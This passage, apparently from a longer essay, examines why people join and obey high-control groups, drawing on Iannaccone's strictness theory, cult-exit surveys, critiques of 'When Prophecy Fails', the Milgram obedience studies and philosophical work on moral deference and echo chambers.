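If people weigh gains and losses, it is puzzling that anyone joins a group that forbids ordinary pleasures and makes its members look strange. To explain this, *Sacrifice and stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) treats religion as a "club good", something people produce and enjoy together. Singing, worship and mutual help are all better when the other members take part wholeheartedly. This creates a free-rider problem, since someone can enjoy a warm congregation while contributing very little, and each person who does so makes it a bit less warm.

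Strict rules raise a group's average commitment by driving half-hearted members away. Imagine a congregation of 100 in which half the members give ten hours a week and half give two, so the average is six. The congregation then adopts a demanding rule about dress and outside pastimes. Everyone who gave two hours leaves, and the average among the remaining fifty rises to ten. If those fifty value the improvement more than they dislike the rule, they are better off, even though the rule does nothing useful in itself. Strict rules also limit what members can do outside the group, so members put more of their time into the group.

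The evidence on giving fits this account. Members of strict churches donate more on average, and their donations are spread more evenly, so the high average does not come from a few rich donors.

Iannaccone's theory shows that free and sensible people might prefer a group that makes harsh demands, so such demands are not in themselves a sign of manipulation. But they also make leaving harder because, as Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) points out, members have invested a great deal in a strict church and lose that investment if they go. Iannaccone's account therefore predicts much the same pattern as Zablocki's theory of brainwashing, in which many people drop out and a committed core remains. If strictness works by screening, the people who stay were already unusually committed when they arrived, whereas on Zablocki's theory the group made them so. Barker's comparison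 of joiners with non-joiners gives some support to screening, but it concerns who joined, and Zablocki's theory is about who stays.

Barker's own later work shows why it can be misleading to say that people who freely joined a group also chose what happened to them there. The woman convicted of terrorism whom she interviewed, and whom she calls Amy, had answered an advertisement for yoga classes. Amy liked the group's schools for orphans and its disaster relief, and she did not yet know that it had a guru. After she moved in, leaders told her to stop "intellectualising" whenever she expressed doubts, and they separated members who became too close by sending them to different parts of the world. She came to believe that she had nowhere else to go. At a remote training centre, a trainer sexually abused her and called it a lesson in detachment.

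Barker notes that the vast majority of Aum's ordinary members had no idea that the leaders were planning to release sarin. Joining such a group may show trust in its leader, but it does not show agreement with everything he later asks for.

### Which former members researchers ask

Much of the disagreement about whether members can leave on their own or usually need rescuing comes from which former members are surveyed. Conway, Siegelman and Coggins surveyed 426 former members of 48 groups, and 70 percent of them had been deprogrammed. Langone surveyed 301 former members of 101 groups, and only 13 percent had been deprogrammed. Sixty percent of his respondents had left without outside intervention, and their groups had expelled another 9 percent.

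The two surveys reached different kinds of people. In the first, 44 percent of respondents came from the Unification Church, compared with 5 percent in Langone's. Many parents who joined the early campaigns against cults had children who had been through the church's camp at Booneville in California, where recruiting was more systematic and effective than elsewhere. Langone used to warn colleagues about the "Moonification" of the whole subject. His respondents had joined later, at about 25 rather than 21, and had stayed for an average of 6.7 years rather than 2.7.

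Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reviewed several studies and reported that people who had left on their own condemned their former groups considerably less than people who had been deprogrammed. One possible reason is that deprogrammers taught their captives to see the group as evil. Another is that parents hired deprogrammers mainly when the group was treating their child badly. Surveys of people who have already left cannot easily distinguish between these explanations.

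Neither survey used a random sample, and nobody has a complete list of former members to draw one from. People who left quietly and never thought about the group again are the least likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Barker avoided this problem by starting with everyone who attended a workshop and tracking them from then on. But two years is a short time, and the members who found it hardest to leave would still have been in the group.

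### "When Prophecy Fails"

If followers can judge for themselves, we would expect them to leave when their leader is plainly wrong. For decades the standard evidence against this was *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. Martin predicted that a great flood would strike on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first.

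Neither the saucers nor the flood came. In the early hours of the 21st, Martin received a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. The book reported that committed members believed more firmly than ever and that the group, which had shunned publicity, began to seek converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or the facts. He argued that the members had given up so much for the prophecy that they found it easier to explain away its failure than to admit it, and that winning converts made their explanation feel truer.

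Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared this account with a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers and with UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before December 21. One of Martin's chief followers, the physician Charles Laughead, published her prophecy in a magazine in September and followed it up in October. The researchers' own notes describe him and others trying hard to convert five visiting teenagers, telling them that only 144,000 people would be saved. But on Christmas Day, one of the paid observers saw no recruiting.

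The notes also show how far the researchers shaped what they observed. Martin had told Riecken that he was "the favorite son of the Most God", and the group treated him as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken scoffed at Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Laughead followed him outside, and Riecken begged him for help with his doubts. Laughead answered that he had given up just about everything and could not afford to doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken then went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened at this and wrote the message explaining why the flood had not come. Another observer faked messages from space for a member she disliked.

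The group soon broke up. Within months Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later taught as Sister Thedra, and she never defends the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her teachings that followers compiled. Festinger's two accounts disagree about how committed the followers were. According to the 1956 book, only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, one of the group's two bases, were heavily committed. A year later Festinger wrote that Martin's 25 to 30 followers had believed completely.

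The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, for *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly's focus on recruiting was rather narrow, since Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. He also thought that flaws in one study weakened the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly seemed to believe. Both points have some force. Kelly counts only belief in the specific prophecy, and he found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted. Charles Laughead later suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead of their bodies, which sounds very much like dissonance reduction.

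However, Kelly has the better case on the central claim. The group was already seeking converts, so its example cannot show that disappointment made it start, and its behaviour that night is poor evidence because one of the researchers was prompting it. The break-up does not clearly support Kelly either, because police attention, a custody case over the Laugheads' youngest daughter and threats to put Martin in a mental hospital would have scattered many groups whose faith was intact.

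One small group could not settle the matter in any case. In a companion paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argued that the wider literature has survivorship bias, because a group that collapses after a failed prophecy leaves little behind to study. Gordon Melton, a scholar of new religions, had written an influential review arguing that such groups usually survive. Kelly found that two of the five groups Melton relied on disintegrated at once and one lost many members, while nobody could establish what became of a fourth. Other researchers looked for the surge in recruiting after failed predictions and did not find it. Among the Jehovah's Witnesses, failed dates led to less recruiting, though the movement has survived several of them.

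We can therefore no longer safely assume that followers usually cling to a prophecy after events disprove it. Some do, at least for a while, but many leave, and failure seems to weaken most groups. Disappointed followers may not give up much, though. In May 1955, for example, the Laugheads and their eldest daughter were waiting for another flying saucer because a different psychic had told them to expect one.

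## The view that followers obey because they trust the authority or share its cause

Charles Laughead had given up just about everything for Dorothy Martin's prophecy by the time he said he could not afford to doubt it. A few years later Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, found that people would obey a man they had just met even when doing so plainly distressed them. Nobody had spent months breaking down his subjects, and they had no friends in the laboratory to lose. Since they obeyed anyway, some of the obedience in high-control groups may have little to do with what is peculiar to those groups.

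### Milgram's procedure

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, described the first version. He recruited forty men aged 20 to 50, among them postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers, for what he called a study of memory. He paid them $4.50 each and told them the money was theirs whatever happened after they arrived. Each session went as follows:

1. The participant met a stern experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a likeable man of 47 who seemed to be another volunteer. Both were playing a part.
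2. The two volunteers drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the participant always got that role.
3. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and fixed an electrode to his wrist. He said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would do no permanent damage.
4. The participant sat down at a machine with thirty switches, running from 15 to 450 volts. The labels began at "Slight Shock" and went up to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". He received a real shock of 45 volts as a sample.
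5. He then tested the learner on pairs of words. Each time the learner gave a wrong answer, he had to announce the voltage, press the switch and move up one switch for the next mistake.
6. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the participant to count silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the participant heard nothing more from him.

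The learner never received a shock. Whenever a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted prods in a fixed order. He started with "Please continue" or "Please go on". If that failed, he said, "The experiment requires that you continue", then "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the participant still refused, the session ended.

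Milgram had asked fourteen psychology students to predict the result, and on average they expected about 1 percent of people to reach 450 volts. Of the 40 men tested, 26 did, and nobody stopped before 300. Many sweated, trembled, stuttered or dug their fingernails into their skin. Fourteen of the men had fits of nervous laughter, and Milgram had to halt one session because the man was convulsing. Any explanation of why they continued has to account for their distress.

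### How the results changed with the situation

Milgram went on to run 23 versions, most with 20 or 40 people. In the standard version, the learner also shouted protests through the wall. At 150 volts he demanded to be let out and, as Scientific American quotes him, cried "I refuse to go on!"

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 versions of Milgram's experiment in which going to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 43.6 percent went to 450 volts, so most eventually refused. The obedience rate varied greatly with the situation.

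| Situation | Went to 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version, with protests through the wall | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Experimenter left the room | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting instructions | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chose the level of each shock | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The figure for conflicting experimenters comes from the second of that version's two parts. Haslam and colleagues used the second part because the first ended at 150 volts, so nobody could have reached 450 in it. People rarely went to the end when one experimenter told them to stop, but two experimenters disagreeing in a laboratory is a much simpler case than rival authorities in a church or a party.

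Peers lowered obedience much more than they raised it. When two fellow teachers refused, the number of participants who went to the end fell from 25 to 4, but when two urged the participant on, it rose only to 29. Participants were much more willing to help with the shocks than to give them. When they only read out the words and someone else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 carried on to the end. In another version, where the learner was a friend or relative, 3 of 20 went to the end.

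### The agentic state

Milgram explained his results by saying that people can act in two ways. When they act autonomously, they direct their own behaviour and feel responsible for it. In what he called the agentic state, they come to see themselves as "an instrument carrying out the wishes of others" (Milgram 1974, quoted in Birney, Reicher and colleagues 2022, *Engaged followership and toxic science*). A person in this state may still think the act is wrong but no longer feels that it is his own. On this account, Milgram's participants obeyed the experimenter without agreeing with him or deferring to his moral judgment.

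Several results fit. The men's distress suggests they knew they were doing harm. Obedience fell sharply when the experimenter was not there to take responsibility, and it was highest when someone else pressed the switch.

More recent experiments have tried to measure people's sense of authorship over their acts indirectly, by asking them to judge the time between pressing a button and its effect. People judge the gap to be shorter when they press voluntarily than when they press involuntarily. *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context* explains the method and reports that people feel less authorship over their actions, and less responsibility for them, when they follow orders. In a brain-imaging study, *When the brain says "No!"* (2024), participants who gave more shocks on command showed a weaker sense of authorship, but the strength of that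 feeling was unrelated to how often they refused. Orders seem to change how an act feels to the person doing it, but that feeling may be a result of obeying rather than the reason for it.

Milgram's own data also contain evidence against the agentic state. After the experiment, he asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the learner, the experimenter and themselves. People who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they gave themselves. Grzyb and Doliński (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend Milgram on this point. They argue that people who had just given all the shocks were likely to blame themselves, whatever they had felt at the time. That is plausible, but if they are right, nobody can test the theory by asking participants afterwards.

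### Engaged followership

The social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's participants heard two people making opposite moral claims on them and followed the one they identified with more. (Nick Haslam, of the pooled analysis, is a different psychologist.) They reject the idea that participants stopped feeling responsible. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, write that people who do evil under authority do it "knowingly not blindly", because they have come to see it as a service to something good, which in Milgram's laboratory was science.

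Proponents of this view call it engaged followership, and they think it also describes committed Nazis. Adolf Eichmann organised the transport of millions of Jews to their deaths. He worked out many of the details himself, and he disobeyed Heinrich Himmler when he thought Himmler was not faithful enough to the plan.

This theory comes much closer to moral deference. Birney and colleagues say that participants have reservations but obey because they think what they are doing is right, and that this belief rests partly on trust in the scientist who tells them it is worthwhile. A postal clerk in New Haven had no way to judge whether the research justified the pain, so he took the experimenter's word for it.

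Haslam and Reicher's best-known evidence is the fourth prod, in which the experimenter told people they had no choice. People typically refused at that point, though they often went on when he appealed to the needs of the experiment. If people simply submitted to orders, the plainest order should have worked best.

The psychologist Jerry Burger found the same pattern in 2009. Ethical rules no longer allow Milgram's full procedure, so Burger stopped at 150 volts. He chose that point because 79 percent of the people who went past it in one of Milgram's versions had continued to the end. According to the philosopher Künstler (*Understanding the Actions of Milgram's Subjects in Terms of Anscombe's Conception*, 2024), the fourth prod had no effect on anyone in Burger's study. Burger and two colleagues later reported that people complied less as the prods became more forceful (summarised in FORRT's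 *Obedience to Authority*).

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the prods always came in the same order. Only people who had already resisted the first three heard the fourth, and they might well have refused a fourth polite request too. Grzyb and Doliński also reply that a polite request from someone in charge can still work as an order, and that the fourth prod broke a promise that participants could withdraw at any time. The second reply fits the modern versions better than the original, since the promise Milgram described in 1963 was only that participants could keep their money.

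Haslam and Reicher also draw on Milgram's archive at Yale. After the sessions Milgram praised participants for their contribution to science, and one typical reply read, "I am happy to have been of service". Milgram wrote in his notebooks that people had come to the laboratory to contribute to an important scientific enterprise, which shows that he saw some of the appeal of this explanation himself. The replies are weaker evidence, because participants wrote them after Milgram had told them they had done something valuable, and people who had agreed to shock a stranger had good reason to want to believe him.

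The third kind of evidence compares different versions of Milgram's experiment. *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012), by Reicher, Haslam and a colleague, reported that obedience rose and fell with how far participants were likely to identify with the experimenter or the learner. But the estimates of identification came from social psychologists and students, not from Milgram's participants, and at least some of the psychologists probably knew the results of the famous versions. Grzyb and Doliński add that in one standard version the experts thought participants would identify more with the learner, yet more than 60 percent of participants went to the end. The pattern across versions could still be real, but it does not show that the obedient participants identified with the experimenter.

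When Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, 19 of 40 people obeyed fully, compared with 26 of 40 in the same version at Yale. Haslam and Reicher attribute the drop to weaker identification with science. But when Milgram ran that version at Yale with different actors, only 20 of 40 obeyed. Changing the actors had almost as large an effect as losing Yale's prestige, and in the pooled analysis the setting made no reliable difference.

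### The "toxic science" studies

Birney and colleagues tested engaged followership with an unpleasant online task, since they could not ask people to shock anyone. Participants saw thirty photographs of groups of people and had to choose an insulting word for each group, such as "stupid" or "cruel". The first photograph showed the Ku Klux Klan and the last showed a family walking in a park, so the task became more unpleasant as it went on. Participants could stop at any time by pressing a button. Some read that they were helping neuroscience, and others that they were helping social science, which the public tends to regard as less scientific. If people obey for the sake of science, the neuroscience group should have completed more photographs.

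In the first study, with 198 postgraduate students, the neuroscience group averaged 22.8 pictures and the social science group 18.1. The second study found a smaller gap, 27.5 to 25.8, among the 396 people who had clearly understood the task. The gap disappeared when the researchers included the other 124 people they had tested. The third study, with 382 people, found no difference. Birney and colleagues suggest that this was because they ran it in December 2020, when the pandemic had raised the standing of social science. They had foreseen this problem and asked participants how important each science was, and the two got similar ratings. That fits their explanation, but the earlier studies hadn't asked the question, so there is no way to tell whether the pandemic had changed the ratings. Participants still rated neuroscience as the harder science.

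The fourth study dropped the comparison and asked 306 people what they had thought of the task. Those who saw it as proper science also tended to trust the researchers and feel glad they had taken part, which in turn went with labelling more pictures. Birney and colleagues infer that respect for science leads to these feelings, and that the feelings lead to obedience. But the direct correlation between seeing the study as scientific and the number of pictures labelled was almost zero (0.01). People also answered the questions after the task, when those who had finished it may have wanted to think well of it.

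Even if the result had been clear, this task differs from Milgram's because choosing a rude word for a photograph hurts nobody and no experimenter sits in the room. Grzyb and Doliński made this objection to an earlier study that used the same task, and it applies here too.

### Interviews, tapes and new experiments

Milgram's staff interviewed participants straight after their sessions. The sociologists Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz have analysed the recordings and use them in *Explaining Milgram* to argue for their own explanation. Of the 46 participants they studied, 11 said without prompting that they had continued because the experiment was important. Birney and colleagues cite this number in support of engaged followership, while Grzyb and Doliński cite the same research against it because participants gave many other reasons. It seems to me that belief in science motivated some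 participants but that it cannot be the general explanation.

Recordings of Milgram's sessions raise another difficulty for this view. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of 136 recordings by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy. For each shock, the participant, acting as teacher, was supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. No fully obedient participant followed this procedure throughout. They broke it in 48.4 percent of shock sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it. Participants who eventually refused to continue broke it in 30.6 percent of theirs.

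Someone who cared about the memory research would probably not have ruined the data with these errors. The two groups may differ partly because errors increased as the protests grew louder and those who quit missed the later stages. Panic may also have caused errors. But whatever made the obedient participants keep pressing the switch, they were not doing the rest of the job as careful research assistants would.

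Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, tested the role of science more directly. They ran the shortened procedure with a small device connected to a computer, and told some participants that it was a scientific study and others that it was marketing research. Some sessions took place at a university and some elsewhere. Neither change significantly affected obedience, which stayed close to Milgram's levels. Supporters of engaged followership could answer that people can identify with a company's project too, but if any project will do, the theory is no longer much use for predicting who will obey.

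In their October 2025 experiment, Grzyb and Doliński asked whether people would be more reluctant to shock someone they had taught. Forty participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner his syllables before the test, and another forty only tested him. Nine of the teachers refused before the end of the shortened procedure, compared with four of the examiners. The difference was not statistically significant, and a second analysis gave some support for no difference. The experimenter did have to prod the teachers more often, and that result was significant. Grzyb and Doliński conclude that a few minutes of teaching "tremendously influenced" what people did, a much stronger claim than these results support. They fairly point out that the rival theory, engaged followership, makes no clear prediction here, because teaching might commit a participant more to the research or more to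 the learner.

Le and Caspar (2026), in *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, measured identification in the participants themselves and used real, mildly painful shocks. People who identified strongly with the experimenter refused harmful orders about as often as people who did not. Those who identified less did feel a stronger sense of agency when they refused than when they obeyed, while the others showed no such difference. Refusing was linked instead to how responsible people felt and to their general attitudes to authority. This is the most direct test of engaged followership so far, and the theory's main prediction failed. However, Le and Caspar did not try to make anyone identify with the experimenter, and volunteers probably do not feel strongly about a researcher.

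### The difficulty of refusing to someone's face

A simpler explanation is that people dread making a scene. Milgram noticed that participants were afraid of seeming arrogant or rude if they stopped. Künstler compared versions of Milgram's experiment in another 2024 paper, and Grzyb and Doliński report the figures. An average of 11.25 percent of participants continued to the end when they could stop without openly clashing with the experimenter, compared with 54.61 percent when stopping required a clash.

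This would explain why people carried on despite suffering so much, and why so few carried on when the experimenter was out of the room. It may also explain the response to the fourth prod, because a person who has refused three times has already had the embarrassing confrontation and has little left to avoid. The comparison is imperfect, since the versions in which people could stop quietly may also have put less pressure on them to go on. But it is hard to see why people who believed in the research would need the experimenter in the room to continue.

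Künstler himself thinks that participants were keeping to rules they had accepted at the start. He thinks they felt committed and took each prod to mean that the experimenter would not release them, which helps explain why polite prods could work. The tapes fit this explanation poorly, though, because participants freely broke most of the rules and kept only the one about pressing the switch.

### From an hour in a laboratory to years in a movement

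*Ordinary Organizations* (2009) notes that critics have long accused researchers of overgeneralising from obedience experiments. But the finding that it takes very little to make many ordinary people do something they find abhorrent does carry over well. A follower's obedience to a terrible order is therefore not enough to show that a group has changed his beliefs or values.

Milgram's experimenter had none of the personal hold that Asahara had over his followers. He was a stranger whose authority came from his role, which makes him closer to an official than a prophet in Weber's terms. The participants never had to adopt his beliefs or give up their own, and they could go home to their families afterwards. The experiment can show how people behave when they face an authority they have no special attachment to, but not what happens to someone who has spent six years learning to see the world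 as a guru sees it.

The laboratory explanations also work best when the authority is present. In two of Milgram's versions the experimenter left and no fellow teacher took his place, and only 24 of the 80 participants went to the end. Zablocki's "deployable agent" goes on obeying when nobody is watching. Ikuo Hayashi was on a train full of strangers and could have stepped off with the bag unopened, without defying anyone to his face. Fear of a confrontation might explain why he accepted the order, but it explains much less well why he pierced the bag.

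Engaged followership may therefore fit Aum better than it fits the experiments that made it famous. Hayashi had given up his career for the group and believed that its leader had a pure heart, a far stronger bond than a volunteer's respect for Yale. Haslam and Reicher have some evidence from a longer study, in which they randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison and gave neither side any lead. The prisoners came to identify with one another and overturned the guards' authority, so the men did not simply adopt their assigned roles. Later, a committed group plotted to set up a much harsher regime. The study was still short, and the men knew they were being studied, but it suggests that shared conviction can grow over days in a way that it can't during an hour-long experiment.

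If followers obey because they trust the leader or share his cause, they should keep obeying when he is away, and stop when they lose faith in him or conclude that he has betrayed the cause. If they obey because they no longer feel responsible, holding them personally accountable should make them less likely to obey. If they mainly dread a confrontation, a way to refuse without one should help. Murai told Aum's attackers that they could refuse, but all five went ahead.

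## The view that deference is reasonable and the trusted sources are at fault

Ikuo Hayashi may have pierced the bag because he believed in Shoko Asahara, but that doesn't settle whether it was unreasonable to believe in him. Some philosophers think that followers who go badly wrong often reason about as well as anyone else, and that the sources they have learned to trust are at fault.

Nobody can check most of what they believe. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that on many scientific questions, people outside a field meet their obligations almost entirely by deferring to those inside it. Hayashi's own patients did this when they let him operate on their hearts.

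### When it makes sense to follow an authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed the best-known test of legitimate authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is legitimate for someone if that person would act better on the reasons he already has by following its directives than by deciding for himself. A diabetic has his own reasons to stay healthy, and he will probably serve them better by taking the insulin dose his doctor prescribes than by guessing. The doctor's authority does not extend to whom he should marry. Raz later added that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

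On Raz's account, an authority's directive replaces the follower's own weighing of the reasons. A patient who overrules his doctor whenever they disagree is no more reliable than he was without a doctor. But Raz did not think that followers must accept everything. He distinguished great mistakes from clear ones, using a long sum as his example. The total may be wrong by thousands without anyone being able to tell unless they add it up again, but if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that it is wrong. Someone who defers can therefore still reject a clearly mistaken order without redoing the authority's reasoning.

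In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's approach to cover beliefs, including moral and religious ones. In her view, I am justified in believing something on another person's authority if I conscientiously judge that doing so is more likely to give me the truth than working it out myself. In another version, I judge instead that a belief formed this way is more likely to survive my own careful reflection than one I worked out myself.

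These two tests can give different results for the same follower. Raz's depends on whether the follower really does better by deferring, while Zagzebski's depends on the follower's honest judgment, which can be mistaken. Hayashi plainly did not do better, so he failed Raz's test. But if he looked carefully at Asahara in 1989 and concluded that the guru understood more than he did, he may have passed Zagzebski's. He stopped believing in Asahara when he reflected after his arrest, but he could not have foreseen that when he joined.

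### The dispute over moral testimony

Many people who happily defer to doctors find it odd to defer on questions of right and wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives the example of someone wondering whether eating meat is permissible. He can ask a friend whether animals suffer and believe her answer. But if he also takes her word that eating meat is wrong, without hearing any reasons, he seems to have skipped something he should have done himself.

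What he lacks, according to Hills, is moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words, and work out the answer in similar cases she has not met before. People acquire these abilities by practice, as they learn to swim, and being told the answer is not enough. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

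1. An action has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
2. Someone who simply takes another person's word acts without grasping those reasons.
3. The action may therefore be right, but it lacks moral worth.
4. A virtuous person acts from moral understanding, so relying on someone else's word falls short of the ideal.

A shopkeeper might give the right change only because someone he trusts told him to. He may have good motives, and he cheats nobody. But if a customer hands him too much money by mistake, he may have to ask that person what to do. This kind of deference can leave a follower needing guidance in every new case, which would suit the leader of a high-control group.

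The philosopher Julia Markovits rejects the second premise. If a doctor tells me to take a medicine, I have good reason to take it, and if I take it for that reason, I seem to have done the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that the doctor has an expertise I lack, and that Markovits cannot easily account for the same difference in moral cases. The difference is real, but it shows only that the expert deserves more credit than the person who listens to her, who may still deserve some.

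Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is modest. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that relying on moral testimony is often less than ideal but denies that this makes it bad. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* allows that deferring might be second best and still almost always be the right choice, because the alternative is to risk doing wrong. Hills herself draws an analogy with drinking. A temperate person has one glass of wine, but someone who cannot stop at one should not try to copy her. Likewise, some people with poor moral judgment would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and who should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist.

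David Enoch defends deference more strongly in *Moral Deference*, by starting from the harm that a mistake might do to others:

1. Other things being equal, people are morally obliged to minimise their risk of doing wrong.
2. On some questions, another person is more likely than I am to judge correctly.
3. By deferring to that person, I lower my risk of doing wrong.
4. So morality sometimes requires me to defer.

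Lederman (2026), in *Moral Deference and the War in Gaza*, quotes Enoch's main example, in which someone votes to fund a war that he wrongly believes is justified, and innocent people die. If he did everything he could to find out whether the war was justified, he can at least say so. But he cannot honestly say that if he ignored Alon, a moral expert who told him before the vote that the war was indefensible. Enoch agrees that it would be more praiseworthy for the voter to understand the matter himself, but understanding takes time, and other people may suffer in the meantime. This is a good answer to Hills, because the voter's moral development does not help the people being bombed.

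The weak point is that the voter has to know who the expert is. Suppose he judges such questions correctly 70 percent of the time, a real expert 90 percent, and an impressive fraud 30 percent. If he is sure that Alon is an expert, deferring cuts his errors from 30 in 100 to 10. If there is a 50 percent chance that Alon is a fraud, deferring raises his errors from 30 to 40. With these numbers, he should defer only if he is more than two-thirds sure that Alon is an expert.

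*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than we are. If so, the suspicion protects people only while they see the other person as an equal, so it does not protect the followers of a charismatic leader, who do not see the leader that way.

Enoch also advises caution when one mistake would be much worse than the other. This seems to require Hayashi to refuse on the subway train, unless he believed that the group would be destroyed if he did. But people can't use the principle to decide what to do until they have established the facts, as Enoch's own comments on the war in Gaza illustrate. Lederman recounts that Enoch declined to call for a ceasefire in November 2023, arguing that mistakes in either direction would kill innocent people. By March 2024 Enoch no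 longer supported the war, because he thought it had achieved all the deterrence it could and that the Israeli government had become indifferent to the lives of innocent Gazans.

Lederman proposes that people who have not yet formed a considered judgment should defer for now to international humanitarian law instead of an individual expert. He admits the law is an imperfect guide, but many lawyers drafted it over decades, and no single leader can change it overnight. Asahara, by contrast, could license a killing that his own precepts forbade.

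### Nguyen on choosing the wrong guide

*Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (Nguyen 2018) examines how people find reliable experts. A driver who knows nothing about engines can still tell a good mechanic from a bad one by whether the car starts after the repair. He cannot judge particle physicists directly, but he can see that nuclear reactors run, and the engineers who build them rely on the physicists' work. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it offers outsiders no such test and has no links to a field that does. On an island, only people who already have the relevant expertise can recognise it in others.

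Nguyen thinks morality is a plausible example, though he does not try to prove it. A person with bad moral judgment would not recognise a wise adviser's advice as good. The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that moral experts are useless because the people who need them cannot identify them. Nguyen answers that hardly anyone is a complete moral novice. Someone who knows he has a blind spot about racial jokes may notice that his friend Jed is sensible about everything else, and give up a Halloween costume because Jed says it is insensitive. People can even recognise someone wiser than themselves, such as a teacher whose arguments keep changing their minds. But in each case they rely on their own judgment to choose a guide, so a person whose judgment is bad enough will choose bad guides.

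This makes an early error worse. For example, suppose two guides answer ten yes-or-no moral questions. The good guide gets all ten right, and the bad guide gets only two. Maya trusts whichever guide agrees with her more often.

1. Maya starts with four correct answers, including the two that the bad guide gets right. The good guide agrees with her on those four questions. The bad guide agrees with her on eight, because they share two correct answers and six wrong ones.
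2. She naturally decides that the bad guide is the wiser of the two.
3. They differ on two questions, and Maya is right about both. Since the guide has seemed so reliable, she gives way, and now has only two correct answers.
4. When she next compares the guides, the good one agrees with her on two questions out of ten and looks worse than before.

Ben uses the same method but starts with seven correct answers, again including the two that the bad guide gets right. The good guide agrees with him on seven questions and the bad guide on five, so Ben chooses the good guide and ends up with all ten correct, though he was no more careful than Maya. Real people also judge guides by how well they explain things and what they notice, but Nguyen points out that judging these things takes the same moral ability.

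He calls the result a runaway echo chamber and thinks it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Bert Baumgaertner used computer models to test the obvious remedy, which is to listen to everyone equally instead of choosing whom to listen to. It helped only if the most confident people were also the most likely to be right. Otherwise, it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched.

However, people may not always need moral expertise to spot an untrustworthy moral adviser. Leaders who give moral guidance often make factual claims too, and followers can check some of these. Dorothy Martin's followers could see that the flood she predicted had not come. A failed prophecy is a reason to trust a leader less, though it does not refute the leader's ethics. Even people with very bad principles can usually tell when someone they love is suffering. The danger of being misled is greatest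 when followers cannot easily test a leader's claims and do not see the people harmed.

### Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles

Maya got into trouble through her own choices, but other people can also corrupt someone's sources, as *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) explains. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Someone who gets all his news from friends who share his politics is in a bubble, and he can escape it by reading something else. In an echo chamber, members learn to distrust outsiders and to place very high trust in insiders, so they may hear plenty of outside views and believe none of them.

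Hearing from outsiders can even strengthen an echo chamber. Suppose a leader tells his followers that outsiders will call them a cult because they fear the truth. When outsiders do, his prediction has come true, which gives his followers some reason to trust him more. Nguyen gives a real example from Pizzagate, an American conspiracy theory that a pizza restaurant was holding child slaves. One believer, Edgar Welch, went in with a rifle to investigate, found no slaves and gave himself up to the police. Members of the online forum where the theory had grown decided he was a paid actor.

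Several studies have found that American liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites, and some researchers concluded that echo chambers do not exist. Nguyen replies that the studies are evidence only against bubbles, since they measured what people read and not whom they trusted. He is right, but finding an echo chamber therefore requires direct evidence about trust, which is harder to collect than records of which websites people visit.

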